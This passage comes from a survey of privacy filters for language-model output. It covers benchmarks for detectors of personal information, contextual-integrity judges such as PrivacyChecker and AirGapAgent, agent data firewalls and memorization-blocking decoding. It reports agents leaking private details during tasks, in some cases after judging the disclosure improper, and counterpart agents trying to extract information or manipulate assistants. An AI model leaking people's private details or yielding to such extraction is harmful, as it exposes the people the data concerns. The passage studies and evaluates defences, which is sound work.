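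The ServiceNow team attributes much of Privacy Filter's top-tier recall to its broad labels for accounts and ID numbers, and found that it still had difficulty detecting religion. Its F1 fell by two-thirds when the team required exact spans. A filter that gets a span's edges wrong either leaves part of the identifier visible or hides nearby words.

The two language models may owe some of their lead to the synthetic text. The team notes that generated records tend to express religion or illness in distinctive words, such as "Religion: Catholic". Real people are often less direct. The tiers are also uncertain, because the two people who checked 510 items disagreed about the tier of almost one in ten. Every detector did poorly on names when it had to identify first names and surnames separately. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (Pham, Kairouz and colleagues, 2025) likewise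 reports systematic failures by language models on privacy tasks that depend on recognising names.

Presidio's high score comes from a very different kind of text, the scanned pages of RVL-CDIP. This collection holds 400,000 pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and researchers use it to train software that sorts documents. Annotators searched it by hand for 11 types of sensitive information and found some on 15,956 pages. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, converted 1,773 annotated pages to text and ran four detectors on them. They measured a tool's recall for each type of information as the share of pages containing that type on which the tool detected it.

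| Recall by document | Presidio | Google | Amazon | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Social Security number | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Age | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Date of birth | no such type | 0.82 | no such type | no such type |
| Sex or gender | no such type | 1.00 | no such type | no such type |

None of the tools supported the other seven types, which were place of birth, marital or parental status, home address, home telephone number, citizenship, religion and health. Some tools detect addresses and phone numbers, but they cannot distinguish a person's home from an employer's office.

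Many of the missed Social Security numbers had no label nearby. A detector that looks for a word such as "SSN" close to nine digits will miss a number whose label is at the top of a long column. It will also miss an unlabeled number in brackets after a person's name in a biographical sketch.

The two results for Presidio are compatible. Social Security numbers have nine digits in a standard layout, so they are well suited to pattern matching. *REDACT* puts them in its middle tier, so they do not count towards the 0.07. Larson and Leach also scored each tool only on the types it supports, whereas the ServiceNow team counted unsupported types as misses.

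That choice has a large effect. Social Security numbers and ages make up only 2,561 of the 34,775 items of the 11 types in the whole RVL-CDIP collection. If every item of an unsupported type counted as a miss, Presidio's recall across all 11 types would be about 7% there too, though the exact match is a coincidence. This calculation slightly understates what Presidio can hide. The toolkit has general types for dates, places and phone numbers, so a filter built on it could hide many birth dates without recognising them as birth dates, but it would also hide appointment dates.

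Larson and Leach give no figures for false alarms. A tool that flagged every nine-digit number would do very well on their measure, so the ranking in the table does not show which tool would work best in a product. The ranking does suggest that language models should not simply replace pattern-based methods. Larson and Leach cite tests by Xu and colleagues in which several language models did worse than a pattern-based method at finding Social Security numbers.

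### False alarms in mathematics lessons

Mathematics tutoring is a hard case for detectors because fractions look like dates and long results look like identity numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,000 sessions, containing 115,620 messages, from an American tutoring platform. The platform's own system, built on Presidio, had already removed text it flagged as personal information. The researchers never saw the original text, so they used a language model to judge each removal and fill the gap with invented details or the likely mathematics. People checked samples of the model's work.

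By this count, 65% of the messages the platform had altered contained at least one wrong removal. Its system had also missed personal information, mostly names, in 201 messages. Capitalization made a difference in examples the researchers made up to illustrate the misses, where Presidio found the name in "hey Olivia" but not in "hey olivia".

Zhou and colleagues then tested detectors on the restored transcripts. With its standard large language package, Presidio had a recall of 0.747 and a precision of 0.254, so about three in four of its alarms were wrong. A version with a more advanced named-entity model found slightly more identifiers, with a recall of 0.781, but its precision was lower, at 0.230. In passages full of mathematics, the standard version's precision fell to 0.142.

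Dates accounted for 3,386 of Presidio's 4,358 false alarms (78%), although the transcripts contained only three real ones. Switching off date detection would have raised its precision to about 60% and lost at most three correct detections. A maths tutor is a good example of why Presidio's developers suggest removing unneeded recognizers.

The language models were far more precise than Presidio at similar recall. With a basic instruction, Claude 4.5 Opus reached a precision of 0.911 and a recall of 0.730, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.887 and 0.760. Telling the models about the mathematics brought only a small benefit, although the researchers emphasise it. Marking which messages were mathematical raised Claude's F1 from 0.810 to 0.820 and Gemini's from 0.818 to 0.821, while a general warning about mathematics slightly lowered both models' F1 scores. Most of the improvement over Presidio therefore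 came from using a language model. Some of it may come from the benchmark, since a language model also judged which removals were correct.

Precision was low in other tests too. On synthetic customer-support messages, Uppala found that OpenAI's Privacy Filter had a recall of 0.841 but a precision of 0.462, counting only exact spans as correct. On financial documents, recall was lower than precision (0.490 versus 0.638) because the filter missed details such as employers' names in running text.

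Uppala advises engineers to expect "false-positive rates" of 40 to 55% outside finance. This seems to mean the share of alarms that are wrong rather than the share of harmless replies flagged, since flagging 40% of harmless replies would make a chatbot unusable. The two shares can differ greatly when real disclosures are rare.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an assistant writes a million replies, and 5,000 of them (0.5%) disclose something about a person. A filter with 95% recall catches 4,750 of these and misses 250. Any false alarms come from the 995,000 harmless replies.

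| False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,750 | 995 | 83% |
| 2% | 4,750 | 19,900 | 19% |

Both filters catch the same disclosures, and a false positive rate of 2% sounds low. Yet about four in five alarms from the second filter are false. In general, if *b* is the share of replies that disclose something, *R* is recall and *F* is the false positive rate, then

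precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*).

With the numbers above, false alarms outnumber correct ones when *F* exceeds 0.48%. Precision also falls as disclosures become rarer. If only 100 of the million replies disclose personal information, even the filter with a false positive rate of 0.1% has a precision of about 9%.

Hsu and Berlin estimate that 0.41% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, contain a phone number. Many of those numbers probably belong to businesses or to the users themselves, so replies that expose somebody else's private number must be rarer. Other kinds of personal information would add to the total number of disclosures.

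### Recall at a fixed rate of false alarms

Hsu and Berlin compared detectors by allowing each one to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of WildChat conversations for each type of identifier. They measured recall on two synthetic benchmarks, AI4Privacy and Nemotron, where a detector only had to recognise that a text contained a given type of identifier.

The researchers' own detector, built at Cisco, had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons with their own labels and in 9 of 14 with the benchmarks' original labels. The original labels provide the fairer test because the researchers had trained the detector on labels written to their own definitions.

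Scores for the same detector varied greatly between benchmarks. Under the Cisco labels, NVIDIA's version of GLiNER found 97.9% of the Social Security numbers in Nemotron but only 49.4% of those in AI4Privacy. NVIDIA had trained it on very similar text from another part of Nemotron.

Because the limit applies to each type separately, a filter that checks for 12 types could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations, if no conversation had errors for more than one type. At that rate, the filter in the million-reply example would produce 11,940 false alarms, and its precision would be 28%. A company comparing products needs to know whether a quoted false positive rate covers one type or the whole filter.

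### Choosing the threshold

Hsu and Berlin repeated their test with looser limits, which allow lower thresholds, and the benefit depended heavily on the detector and the type of identifier. These are recall figures on AI4Privacy with their labels:

| Wrongly flagged conversations, at most | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number, Cisco detector | 0.904 | 0.956 | 0.991 |
| Phone number, Privacy Filter | 0.948 | 0.961 | 0.967 |
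| Card number, GLiNER2-PII | 0.568 | 0.706 | 0.815 |
| Card number, NVIDIA GLiNER | 0.685 | 0.705 | 0.707 |

Lowering the detection threshold helped GLiNER2-PII a great deal with card numbers but hardly helped NVIDIA's model. A low threshold cannot recover an identifier that the detector scores near zero or misclassifies. For instance, NVIDIA's model labelled one German card number as a tax number.

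In a million conversations, 4,100 would contain a phone number if the rate in WildChat holds. At the 0.1% false-alarm limit, Cisco's detector would find about 3,710 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. At the 0.5% limit, it would find about 4,060 and raise about 5,000 false alarms. The looser limit therefore adds about 11 false alarms for each extra phone number found. This estimate is rough because it combines recall on synthetic sentences with false alarms on real chats.

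Whether catching one phone number is worth 11 false alarms depends on what the filter does with the text it flags. A clinic or a bank might accept that ratio if its filter masks only the flagged text, but a filter that blocks whole replies would leave 11 customers without an answer. A developer who can set a separate threshold for each type of identifier might accept many false alarms for passport numbers and very few for dates.

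The threshold also has to suit the text being filtered. Hsu and Berlin note that other kinds of text may require new settings, and the tutoring transcripts support this, since a threshold chosen on general chat could perform badly in a lesson on fractions. A company normally needs labelled examples of its own text to set a threshold. Without labels, a developer can limit the total share of conversations that the detector flags and treat every flag as an error. Hsu and Berlin tried a limit of 0.1% and found it too low for phone numbers, because real ones appear in four times as many conversations. Several detectors also gave their maximum score to more conversations than the limit allowed, so no threshold could satisfy it.

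### Several identifiers in one reply

A reply often contains more than one identifier, and one miss can be enough to expose someone. Suppose a reply contains five, and the filter has a 95% chance of catching each, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all five is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so almost one such reply in four reaches the user with at least one identifier visible. To catch all five 95% of the time, the filter would need to catch each one about 99% of the time.

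Real misses are not independent. If the five identifiers are one unusual name repeated, the detector may well miss all of them or none, so the chance of a reply with no missed identifiers stays closer to 95%. If they are a name, an address, an employer, an illness and a birth date, the result depends largely on the types the detector handles worst. With recall of 0.95 on four of them and 0.50 on the illness, the filter would catch all five only 41% of the time, still assuming independence.

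Recall measured by document can hide missed identifiers. A page with two Social Security numbers may count as a success in Larson and Leach's test even if the tool found only one of them. That is enough for a filter that blocks the whole page, but a filter that masks only the detected text would leave the other number visible.

### Redacting what a model actually wrote

In *CTIGuardian*, Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025) applied redaction to model-generated text. They fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023, on reports about cyberattacks. They then measured leakage, which they defined as the share of sensitive items in the training data that appeared word for word in the output.

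Their system uses a second language model to reject suspicious prompts and rewrite replies without the sensitive details. The table shows leakage before and after they added the system, with GPT-4o mini as the second model. The first copy of Llama 2 was trained on reports on software vulnerabilities, and the second on descriptions of attack methods.

| Leakage | First copy, before | After | Second copy, before | After |
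|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 13.64% | 0% | 12.90% | 0% |
| IP addresses | 13.54% | 0% | 12.15% | 0% |
| Domain names | 15.5% | 0% | 21.92% | 1.37% |
| Port numbers | 19.23% | 1.92% | 18.46% | 1.37% |
| Software versions | 19.35% | 6.67% | 20.43% | 5.38% |

The system removed every leaked email and IP address but left some of the short numbers that identify network ports and software versions. When Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, replaced GPT-4o mini, the system still removed every email and IP address but left more of the rest, including 9.68% of software versions for the first copy and 10.75% for the second.

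Batan Arachchige and colleagues report that Presidio let through more personal information than their system in every category and missed some items in unusual formats. But they ran Presidio only on the output, while their own system could also refuse a prompt before the model answered, so some of its advantage may come from the refusals. The study does not separate the effect of refusals from that of output filtering across the full set of prompts.

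They also measured how much of the original meaning survived, on a scale where identical texts score 100%. For the first copy, Presidio's output scored 99.93% and the rewritten output 97.6%. A filter can score higher on this measure by missing personal information, since one that changed nothing would get a perfect score. Delay is a clearer drawback. Rewriting with GPT-4o mini took 1.23 seconds on average, and checking the prompt took another 1.05 seconds, while IBM's extractor for personal information takes about half a millisecond on short texts.

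The models in this experiment are old. Newer language models are better at detecting personal information, at least on the tutoring transcripts. Using the basic instruction on those transcripts, Zhou and colleagues measured a recall of 0.578 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.760 for Gemini 3 Pro. This experiment's sensitive items were also technical details from public reports, and many would not identify a private person. For example, reproducing a port number such as 80 reveals little because it appears in so many documents.

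### How few of the tests used model replies

Most of the published scores describe how well detectors work on text that no assistant wrote in answer to a user.

| | Text | Did it include model replies? |
|---|---|---|
| *REDACT* | Synthetic records in 25 languages | No |
| Larson and Leach | Scanned business documents | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Tutoring chats with restored details | No |
| Uppala | 32 benchmarks, including synthetic messages and news | No |
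| Hsu and Berlin | Real chats for false alarms, synthetic text for recall | Only for false alarms |
| Batan Arachchige and colleagues | Output of two fine-tuned models | Yes |

De Bourcy and colleagues describe OpenAI's tests of Privacy Filter, which also relied mainly on benchmark text. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) compares detectors on text that models write while working through a problem, which is closer to what an output filter would check.

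A language model wrote the records in *REDACT*, but they do not necessarily resemble an assistant's replies. The model was instructed to include particular identifiers, and the records contain 24 labelled items on average. A reply may contain none, or a single phone number whose label is in the user's question.

The difference could raise or lower scores. Assistants usually capitalise names and spell them consistently, which should help a detector that misses lowercase names, as in "hey olivia". But they also paraphrase, so an assistant may turn a diagnosis in a medical record into a remark about somebody's treatment, using none of the words that the detector learned to look for. A vendor that quotes a recall of 97% from scanned forms has good evidence of how well its detector finds Social Security numbers on forms. That figure is at best a guess for replies, and it doesn't measure how well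 the detector finds mentions of illnesses or family circumstances.

A company can measure recall on its own replies, but this takes a lot of reading because disclosures are rare. At a rate of 0.5%, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 replies to find 100 that disclose something. Reading only the replies that the filter flagged is much quicker and gives a good estimate of precision, but it cannot reveal missed disclosures. In the example of a million replies, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the 250 missed disclosures are among more than 994,000 replies that the filter let through, so a reviewer would have to read about 4,000 of those replies to find one.

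## Filters that judge whether a disclosure fits its context

A patient's doctor needs to know the patient's diagnosis, but the patient's employer usually should not know it. A detector that looks for diagnoses treats both disclosures the same way because the wording is the same. If the filter masks diagnoses, the reply is useless to the doctor, but if it lets them through, the employer learns about the illness.

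Developers can work around this by writing a separate policy for each application, as the heating company might for its website and its dispatchers' tool. This works when each application has only one kind of reader. But an email assistant may write to both a doctor and a landlord, and no fixed list of categories suits both. Some researchers therefore have a language model judge whether each disclosure suits its recipient.

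### Contextual integrity

Most of these filters apply contextual integrity, a theory that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 law review article. It holds that a disclosure is proper when it fits the norms of the setting the information came from. The theory describes each flow of information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person it concerns), the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. One such term is confidentiality, which means the recipient agrees not to pass the information on.

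Changing one of these parameters can make a proper disclosure improper. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee's assistant that may mention a medical appointment to the personnel department but not to a colleague who wants to arrange a meeting. Suppose the heating company's assistant writes, "Maria Lopez is unavailable from 10 to 11 because she has a hospital appointment."

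| | Sent to the personnel department | Sent to a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The company's assistant | The company's assistant |
| Recipient | The officer who records medical leave | An engineer arranging a meeting |
| Subject | Maria Lopez | Maria Lopez |
| Type of information | An absence and its medical reason | An absence and its medical reason |
| Terms | In confidence, to record her leave | To find a free hour |
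| Proper disclosure | The whole sentence | Only that she is unavailable from 10 to 11 |

The colleague's version needs an edit that no list of identifiers would suggest. The name has to stay, and the reason has to go.

A filter also cannot rely on sorting recipients into trusted and untrusted. In *NEUROFILTER*, Das and Fioretto (2026) point out that an insurance agent handling a claim may need a patient's policy details but should not receive what the patient told a physician.

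*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of how often the setting matters. The researchers had a language model decide which of 26 personal details would be proper to share in each of eight tasks, such as booking a restaurant table or preparing for a doctor's appointment, and then checked the decisions by hand. Six details were improper in every task: ethnicity, home address, social security number, driving licence number, religion and sexual orientation. The other 20 were proper in some tasks and improper in others. A category list could therefore have settled only six of the 26, and even the home address would surely have been proper to share if one of the tasks had been ordering a delivery.

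### How a language model judges a message

*Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents PrivacyChecker, a method developed at Wuhan University and Microsoft that turns the theory into written instructions for a language model. The researchers designed it for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email on a user's behalf. It requires no training, so developers can use it with any sufficiently capable model.

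Before the agent writes its final message, the model reads the user's request, the results its tools have returned and the history so far. It then writes a record for every flow of information that the message might involve. Each record has five fields that match the theory's parameters. The instructions require separate records for information about different people, times, places or purposes, which stops one verdict from covering both harmless and private facts.

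Next, the model checks whether each detail is absolutely necessary for the task and, if so, whether sharing it with this recipient is acceptable. It returns "A" if both are true and "B" otherwise. In the worked example, a user wants to reply to a colleague about a quarterly report and a medical appointment. The sales figures and the meeting schedule get an A, and the details of the medical appointment get a B.

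A verdict of B means the model should write a high-level summary instead of quoting or paraphrasing the detail. The model composes the message itself and has to follow the verdicts it has just written, because no separate software removes anything.

Wang and colleagues tried putting the instructions in the agent's general prompt, in the description of its email tool, and in a separate checking tool. Only the checking tool works much like an output filter. The agent drafts an email and submits it to the checking tool with a log of its earlier steps. The tool returns its analysis, and the agent revises the draft and resubmits it until the tool finds no leak.

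### PrivacyChecker's results

The argument for a separate judging step is that models can recognise an improper disclosure when asked about it, yet still make one while carrying out a task. With a general instruction to respect privacy, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 98.0% of direct questions about whether a disclosure was proper. When the same model carried out the tasks, it leaked private details in 33.1% of cases. Wang and colleagues found that its reasoning in those cases rarely mentioned privacy.

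PrivacyChecker was tested on 493 invented cases in which an agent had to send a message or post something. A language model scored helpfulness from 0 to 3. The "before" figures were measured with the general privacy instruction already in place.

| | Leaks before | Leaks after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58 | 2.35 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69 | 2.45 |
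| OpenAI o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% | 2.68 | 2.65 |

Wang and colleagues write that PrivacyChecker reduces leakage by more than 75% across diverse models. In their main test of eight model configurations, leakage fell by that much only for DeepSeek-R1, and it fell by 39% for the small Qwen model. On a much smaller set of cases about cultural customs, leakage by one version of Qwen3-14B rose from 16.7% to 36.4% with PrivacyChecker on.

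In a more realistic test, OpenAI's o3 had to search working email and note-taking accounts. It leaked in 26.3% of cases without PrivacyChecker and in 5.3% to 8.7% with it, depending on where the instructions were. When the researchers added a third tool, such as a calendar, 16.7% of cases still leaked with PrivacyChecker, though this test had only 36 cases.

Models have improved greatly since then, and Gupta and colleagues have tested PrivacyChecker with a 2026 model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They used invented workplace decisions, each with a written policy that determined which facts mattered. Even with strict privacy instructions, the model passed on 24.8% of the inappropriate details in at least one of three runs. Applying PrivacyChecker to its output reduced that to about 6%.

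The filter also removed facts that the task needed, cutting the share that got through from 97.0% to 77.9%. Wang and colleagues had found little loss of helpfulness, but they rated it on a four-point scale, which may not register one missing fact in an otherwise good email.

Gupta and colleagues also show which disclosures are hard to judge. Without a filter, GPT-5.6 Sol shared only 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a necessary fact, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9% of those that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision.

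### Limiting what the model receives

A model can correctly judge that a disclosure is unacceptable and still make it. Wang and colleagues examined all 36 leaks that remained with DeepSeek-R1. In 18, the model had wrongly judged the disclosure acceptable. In 11, it had correctly judged the disclosure unacceptable but included the detail anyway. In three, it had overlooked the information flow, and the other four involved unreliable scoring.

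In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o an accurate description of the sensitive flow and told it not to share the information. It still leaked in 4.3% of cases. They present this as a test of how much errors in listing the flows matter, but their prompt also told the model what to decide, so most of the remaining leaks were presumably failures to follow that instruction.

AirGapAgent, an earlier design from Google, avoids this problem by withholding the information from the model that writes the message. The user describes a task, such as booking a table at a particular restaurant. One language model, the minimizer, reads the task and the user's profile and selects the details the task requires. A second model, which sees only those details, then talks to the restaurant. Nothing the restaurant writes reaches the minimizer. If the restaurant asks for something the minimizer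 left out, the system can ask the user for permission to share it.

AirGapAgent is not strictly an output filter. Bagdasarian and colleagues compared it with a single agent that had the whole profile and instructions to protect it. With Google's Gemini Ultra as the model, the single agent withheld 94.4% of the private details when asked ordinary questions, and AirGapAgent withheld 97.2%. When the other party asked misleading questions, the single agent withheld only 45.2%, while AirGapAgent withheld 96.7%. However, AirGapAgent shared only 88.7% of the details the task required, compared with 98.9% for the single agent.

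### Replacing exact details with coarser ones

AirGapAgent either passes a detail in full or withholds it, but many tasks need a less precise version of the detail. A travel agent, for example, needs to know roughly where a family will start its journey, but not the house number. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) describe a data firewall that supplies the less precise version. They revised the design substantially in 2026, and the account below follows the revision.

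The firewall needs a set of rules for each domain, such as travel or insurance. To produce them, a language model compares pairs of conversations between a user's assistant and a company's agent. In one conversation, the company's agent requests only what the task needs, and in the other it tries to obtain more. The model writes rules that permit the first kind of sharing and prevent the second, then refines them as it reads more conversations. Abdelnabi and colleagues use both kinds of conversation because they expect rules based only on the first kind to be too permissive, and rules based only on the second to block necessary facts. The resulting rules ran to 54 lines for insurance, 109 for travel and 203 for property.

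When the assistant needs a fact, it queries the user's stored data. The data goes first to the firewall, a language model that receives only the data and the rules. The firewall does not receive the assistant's query or anything the company's agent has written, so the company cannot influence it. It rewrites the data and passes the new version to the assistant, which then writes to the company. These examples come from a family's holiday:

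| Stored data | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| Names, employer and exact ages of a family of four | Two adults, one teenager and one child |
| Full home address in Paris | Departing from the Paris area |
| Budget of €8,000, with a list of recent purchases | Budget of €8,000 |
| Medical checkups on June 10 and 12 | Not available on June 10 and 12 |
| A named person's strawberry allergy | One family member has a strawberry allergy |
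| Passport number | Nothing |

The rules vary with the domain, as contextual integrity requires. The travel rules allow information about allergies because allergies affect meals, but the property rules block it.

A second firewall converts incoming messages from the company's agent into a fixed set of fields, such as price and star rating, and a program discards anything that has no field. If the agent asks for details of a prescription, the request never reaches the assistant. The 2025 version used language models to apply rules to incoming messages, and its designers suggested a fixed vocabulary as future work.

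### Leakage and task success in the 2026 revision

Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the revised system on 864 attempts by a company's agent to obtain unnecessary information or manipulate the assistant. The figures below come from the 2026 revision and are averages across travel, insurance and property. Leakage is how often attempts to obtain information succeeded. Coverage is the share of the required parts of a plan, such as transport and accommodation, that the assistant completed during those attempts.

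| | Leakage without firewalls | Leakage with both | Coverage without firewalls | Coverage with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9% | 16.8% | 96.3% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9% | 10.2% | 82.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5 | 84.7% | 10.2% | 96.6% | 91.5% |

All three are 2025 models. Two completed more of the task with the firewalls than without them. GPT-5 completed somewhat less, but its plans were rated higher for quality.

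Most of the remaining leaks were details more specific than the test allowed. For instance, the assistant would mention "rock climbing and scuba diving" where the test accepted only "high-risk adventure activities". In other cases, the rules allowed a broad field, such as recent insurance claims, that contained exact items and amounts.

The scores can also overstate how well the firewall works. In one published example, a company asked for a home address so that a courier could deliver diving equipment. The firewall reduced the address to "London region", which is too vague for a delivery, but the model that scored the answer gave it full marks for privacy.

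The 2026 revision also compares the firewalls with an adaptation of AirGapAgent, using GPT-5 on travel tasks. Attempts to obtain information succeeded 67.3% of the time against the adaptation and 5.5% against the two firewalls. Abdelnabi and colleagues say the adaptation does worse because a relevance check has to pass useful details in full, which lets the company's agent obtain them through ordinary conversation. That cannot be the whole explanation, because 64.6% of attempts to obtain details unrelated to the trip also succeeded, and a relevance check should have blocked those details.

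The comparison favoured the firewalls because it included the firewall for incoming messages, which AirGapAgent lacks, and used the same two invented users whose conversations had produced the rules. The second advantage was probably small, since in a separate test GPT-5 leaked in 6.4% of attempts with those users and 9.1% with two others.

### Disagreement about the norms

A filter that judges disclosures needs a standard for what is proper, and people don't always agree on one. When Gupta and colleagues had IT specialists check their labels for three kinds of office task, the specialists agreed with 86.5% of the labels on whether a fact was appropriate to use and 80.6% of the labels on who should have access to it. These were workplace tasks with written policies, so agreement is likely to be lower for family news or friendships.

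Language models can also produce strange norms about what to share. The model used to label the AirGapAgent data marked a job applicant's holiday preferences as appropriate to share with a recruiter, on the grounds that the employer might need certainty when scheduling shifts. Bagdasarian and colleagues call this explanation plausible, and conclude that a model that judges disclosures needs a very specific description of the setting to match users' expectations.

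The designers mainly reply that the norms can be adjusted. AirGapAgent takes a general instruction from the user about how much to share. PrivacyChecker accepts an optional guideline that a company can rewrite to fit its own policies or its country's laws. Wang and colleagues tested a guideline based partly on US health and education privacy law, which reduced GPT-4o's leakage from 8.3% to 7.3% but did not change Qwen3-14B's.

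Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that example conversations show what people did, which may differ from what they would approve of on reflection. They recommend that people review the rules and that users report when the assistant shares too much or too little. But adjustable rules mostly serve the people who can adjust them. If a user's email mentions a sister's illness, the user or the developer decides what the assistant may write about it, and the sister has no say.

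### Judges that repeat the secret

A judge has to describe private information to assess it. For the message about Maria Lopez, PrivacyChecker's analysis would contain her name next to a phrase such as "medical appointment details". Anyone who read the analysis would learn what the message to the colleague left out. The same problem arises when developers apply judges to reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a question before giving its final answer.

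When Wang and colleagues had the models judge without writing out their analysis, leakage rose from 8.3% to 11.4% for GPT-4o and from 15.9% to 30.6% for Qwen3-14B. They also consider the separate checking tool's log an advantage, because developers can use it to monitor the checks. A company that keeps such a log has to protect it as carefully as the original emails.

The data firewall reduces this risk because the assistant cannot repeat a detail it never received, but the assistant also can't reason about that detail. The 2025 version acknowledges this limit and proposes specialist assistants, for medicine or finance, that would work with the full data and send only their conclusions through the firewall. The 2026 revision acknowledges that several coarse details together may still identify someone.

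### The time each check takes

A language model that judges context takes far longer than a detector that only looks for identifiers. Das and Fioretto ran the 2025 version of the firewalls on Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, and measured an extra 2.82 seconds per conversation turn. Their own alternative, which examines the agent's internal activity for signs that a request seeks improper information, took 0.063 milliseconds, but it does not check or edit the reply.

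Abdelnabi and colleagues reply that each firewall in their revised design makes only one short call to a language model per turn. Neither firewall receives the conversation's history, so the amount of text they process does not grow with the conversation. They also expect that smaller models could apply the rules, since the difficult reasoning is done when the rules are written, but they used large models in their tests. PrivacyChecker's separate tool needs another call each time the agent revises a draft. A delay of a few seconds matters much more in a live chat than in an email.

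### Tasks that the rules did not foresee

All these designs depend on knowing the task. Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this by giving AirGapAgent only the general area of a task, such as recommendations, instead of a specific request for a film to watch that evening. The average share of private details it protected fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. The share fell from 95.7% to 50.0% for film recommendations but stayed at 100% for doctor's appointments.

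Rules can also fail by blocking too much. When Das and Fioretto tested the 2025 firewalls in an insurance scenario, only 2.5% of the hostile conversations got past them. But the data firewall removed facts the insurer needed, and the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell from 100% to zero.

The good coverage in the 2026 revision does not refute this result, because the two tests used different versions, models and conversations. Abdelnabi and colleagues checked how much their rules depend on the examples. With half or a quarter of the original conversations, no more than two of 24 attempts at extraction or manipulation succeeded. But for this check they report only how many attempts succeeded, and rules that blocked everything would have done at least as well on that measure.

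They propose that a company maintain the rules much as it maintains those of a network firewall, by testing them on new conversations, having people correct them and writing a separate set for each domain. AirGapAgent instead refers unexpected requests to the user, who may know at once why a doctor needs to ask about exercise. This works best when such requests are rare, since a user who has to approve ten of them to book one holiday may soon stop reading them.

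## Blocking text copied from the training data

A memorization filter stops a model from repeating passages of its training data. It only compares the words of a reply with the words in that data, so it does not need to recognise names, diagnoses or any other type of information.

A model has memorised a training passage if a suitable prompt can make it reproduce the passage. Researchers usually test this by giving the model the start of the passage, often 50 tokens, and comparing its continuation with the original. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) cite earlier findings that larger models memorise more, and that models are most likely to memorise text that appears many times in the training data.

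A memorised passage can expose someone even if it contains no identifier. Suppose a local newspaper wrote, "The baker's son stopped speaking after the fire." A detector would find no name, number or address. But the neighbours would know which family the sentence described, and anyone else could search for it online and find the article, which gives the surname and the street.

### Rejecting a reply or removing a token

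The simplest memorisation filter checks a finished reply, rejects it if it matches the training data, and has the model try again. Ippolito and colleagues point out two weaknesses. If the model assigns nearly all probability to the memorised text, each new attempt produces it again and the user gets no answer, which can hint that the text was in the training data. And if a reply begins with a copied passage then diverges, the full reply doesn't match the training data, so the filter allows it.

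MemFree decoding works while the model generates text. Before the model adds a token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete an n-gram (a sequence of *n* tokens) from the training data. If it would, MemFree sets the token's probability to zero, and the model selects from the rest. Only the n-gram ending in the new token needs checking, because MemFree has already checked the earlier ones.

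Suppose *n* is 4, each word is one token, capitalization is ignored, and the training data consists of the newspaper's sentence. The store then holds five 4-grams, from "the baker's son stopped" to "speaking after the fire". The model has written "The baker's son" and is about to continue.

| Model's first choice | 4-gram it would complete | In the store? | Word written |
|---|---|---|---|
| stopped | the baker's son stopped | Yes | quit |
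| speaking | baker's son quit speaking | No | speaking |
| after | son quit speaking after | No | after |
| the | quit speaking after the | No | the |
| fire | speaking after the fire | Yes | blaze |

The reply is "The baker's son quit speaking after the blaze." It contains none of the five 4-grams, but it still gives all the information that was in the newspaper.

MemFree needs access to the model's probabilities, so a company that receives only finished text from another company's model cannot use it.

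### Storing the training data in a Bloom filter

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every new token would be too slow. MemFree therefore uses a Bloom filter, a compact structure that records which items are in a collection without storing the items.

A Bloom filter is a row of *m* bits that all start at 0. To store an n-gram, the software applies *k* hash functions, each of which converts the n-gram into a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check an n-gram later, it applies the same hash functions and reads the bits at the resulting positions. If any bit is 0, the n-gram was not stored, and if all of them are 1, the software treats it as stored.

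This method never misses a stored n-gram, because storing it set all its bits to 1 and nothing ever sets a bit back to 0. It can raise a false alarm, because other n-grams may happen to have set the same bits. Once the store holds *N* n-grams, the chance that a given bit is still 0 is (1 − 1/*m*)ᵏᴺ, which is close to exp(−*kN*/*m*). A false alarm requires all *k* bits to be 1, so the false positive rate is

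*p* ≈ (1 − exp(−*kN*/*m*))ᵏ.

Ippolito and colleagues accepted a false-positive rate of 1%, which requires seven hash functions and about 9.6 bits for each n-gram. This rate applies to each check. A reply of 50 tokens needs about 50 checks, so it has roughly a 40% chance of at least one accidental block. An accidental block does little harm, since the model only has to choose a different token.

A Bloom filter of the repeated 10-grams in the Pile, a public training collection of about 800 gigabytes, took up 1.6 gigabytes. A filter holding every 10-gram would have taken up 40.5 gigabytes. Running 10,000 checks takes about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

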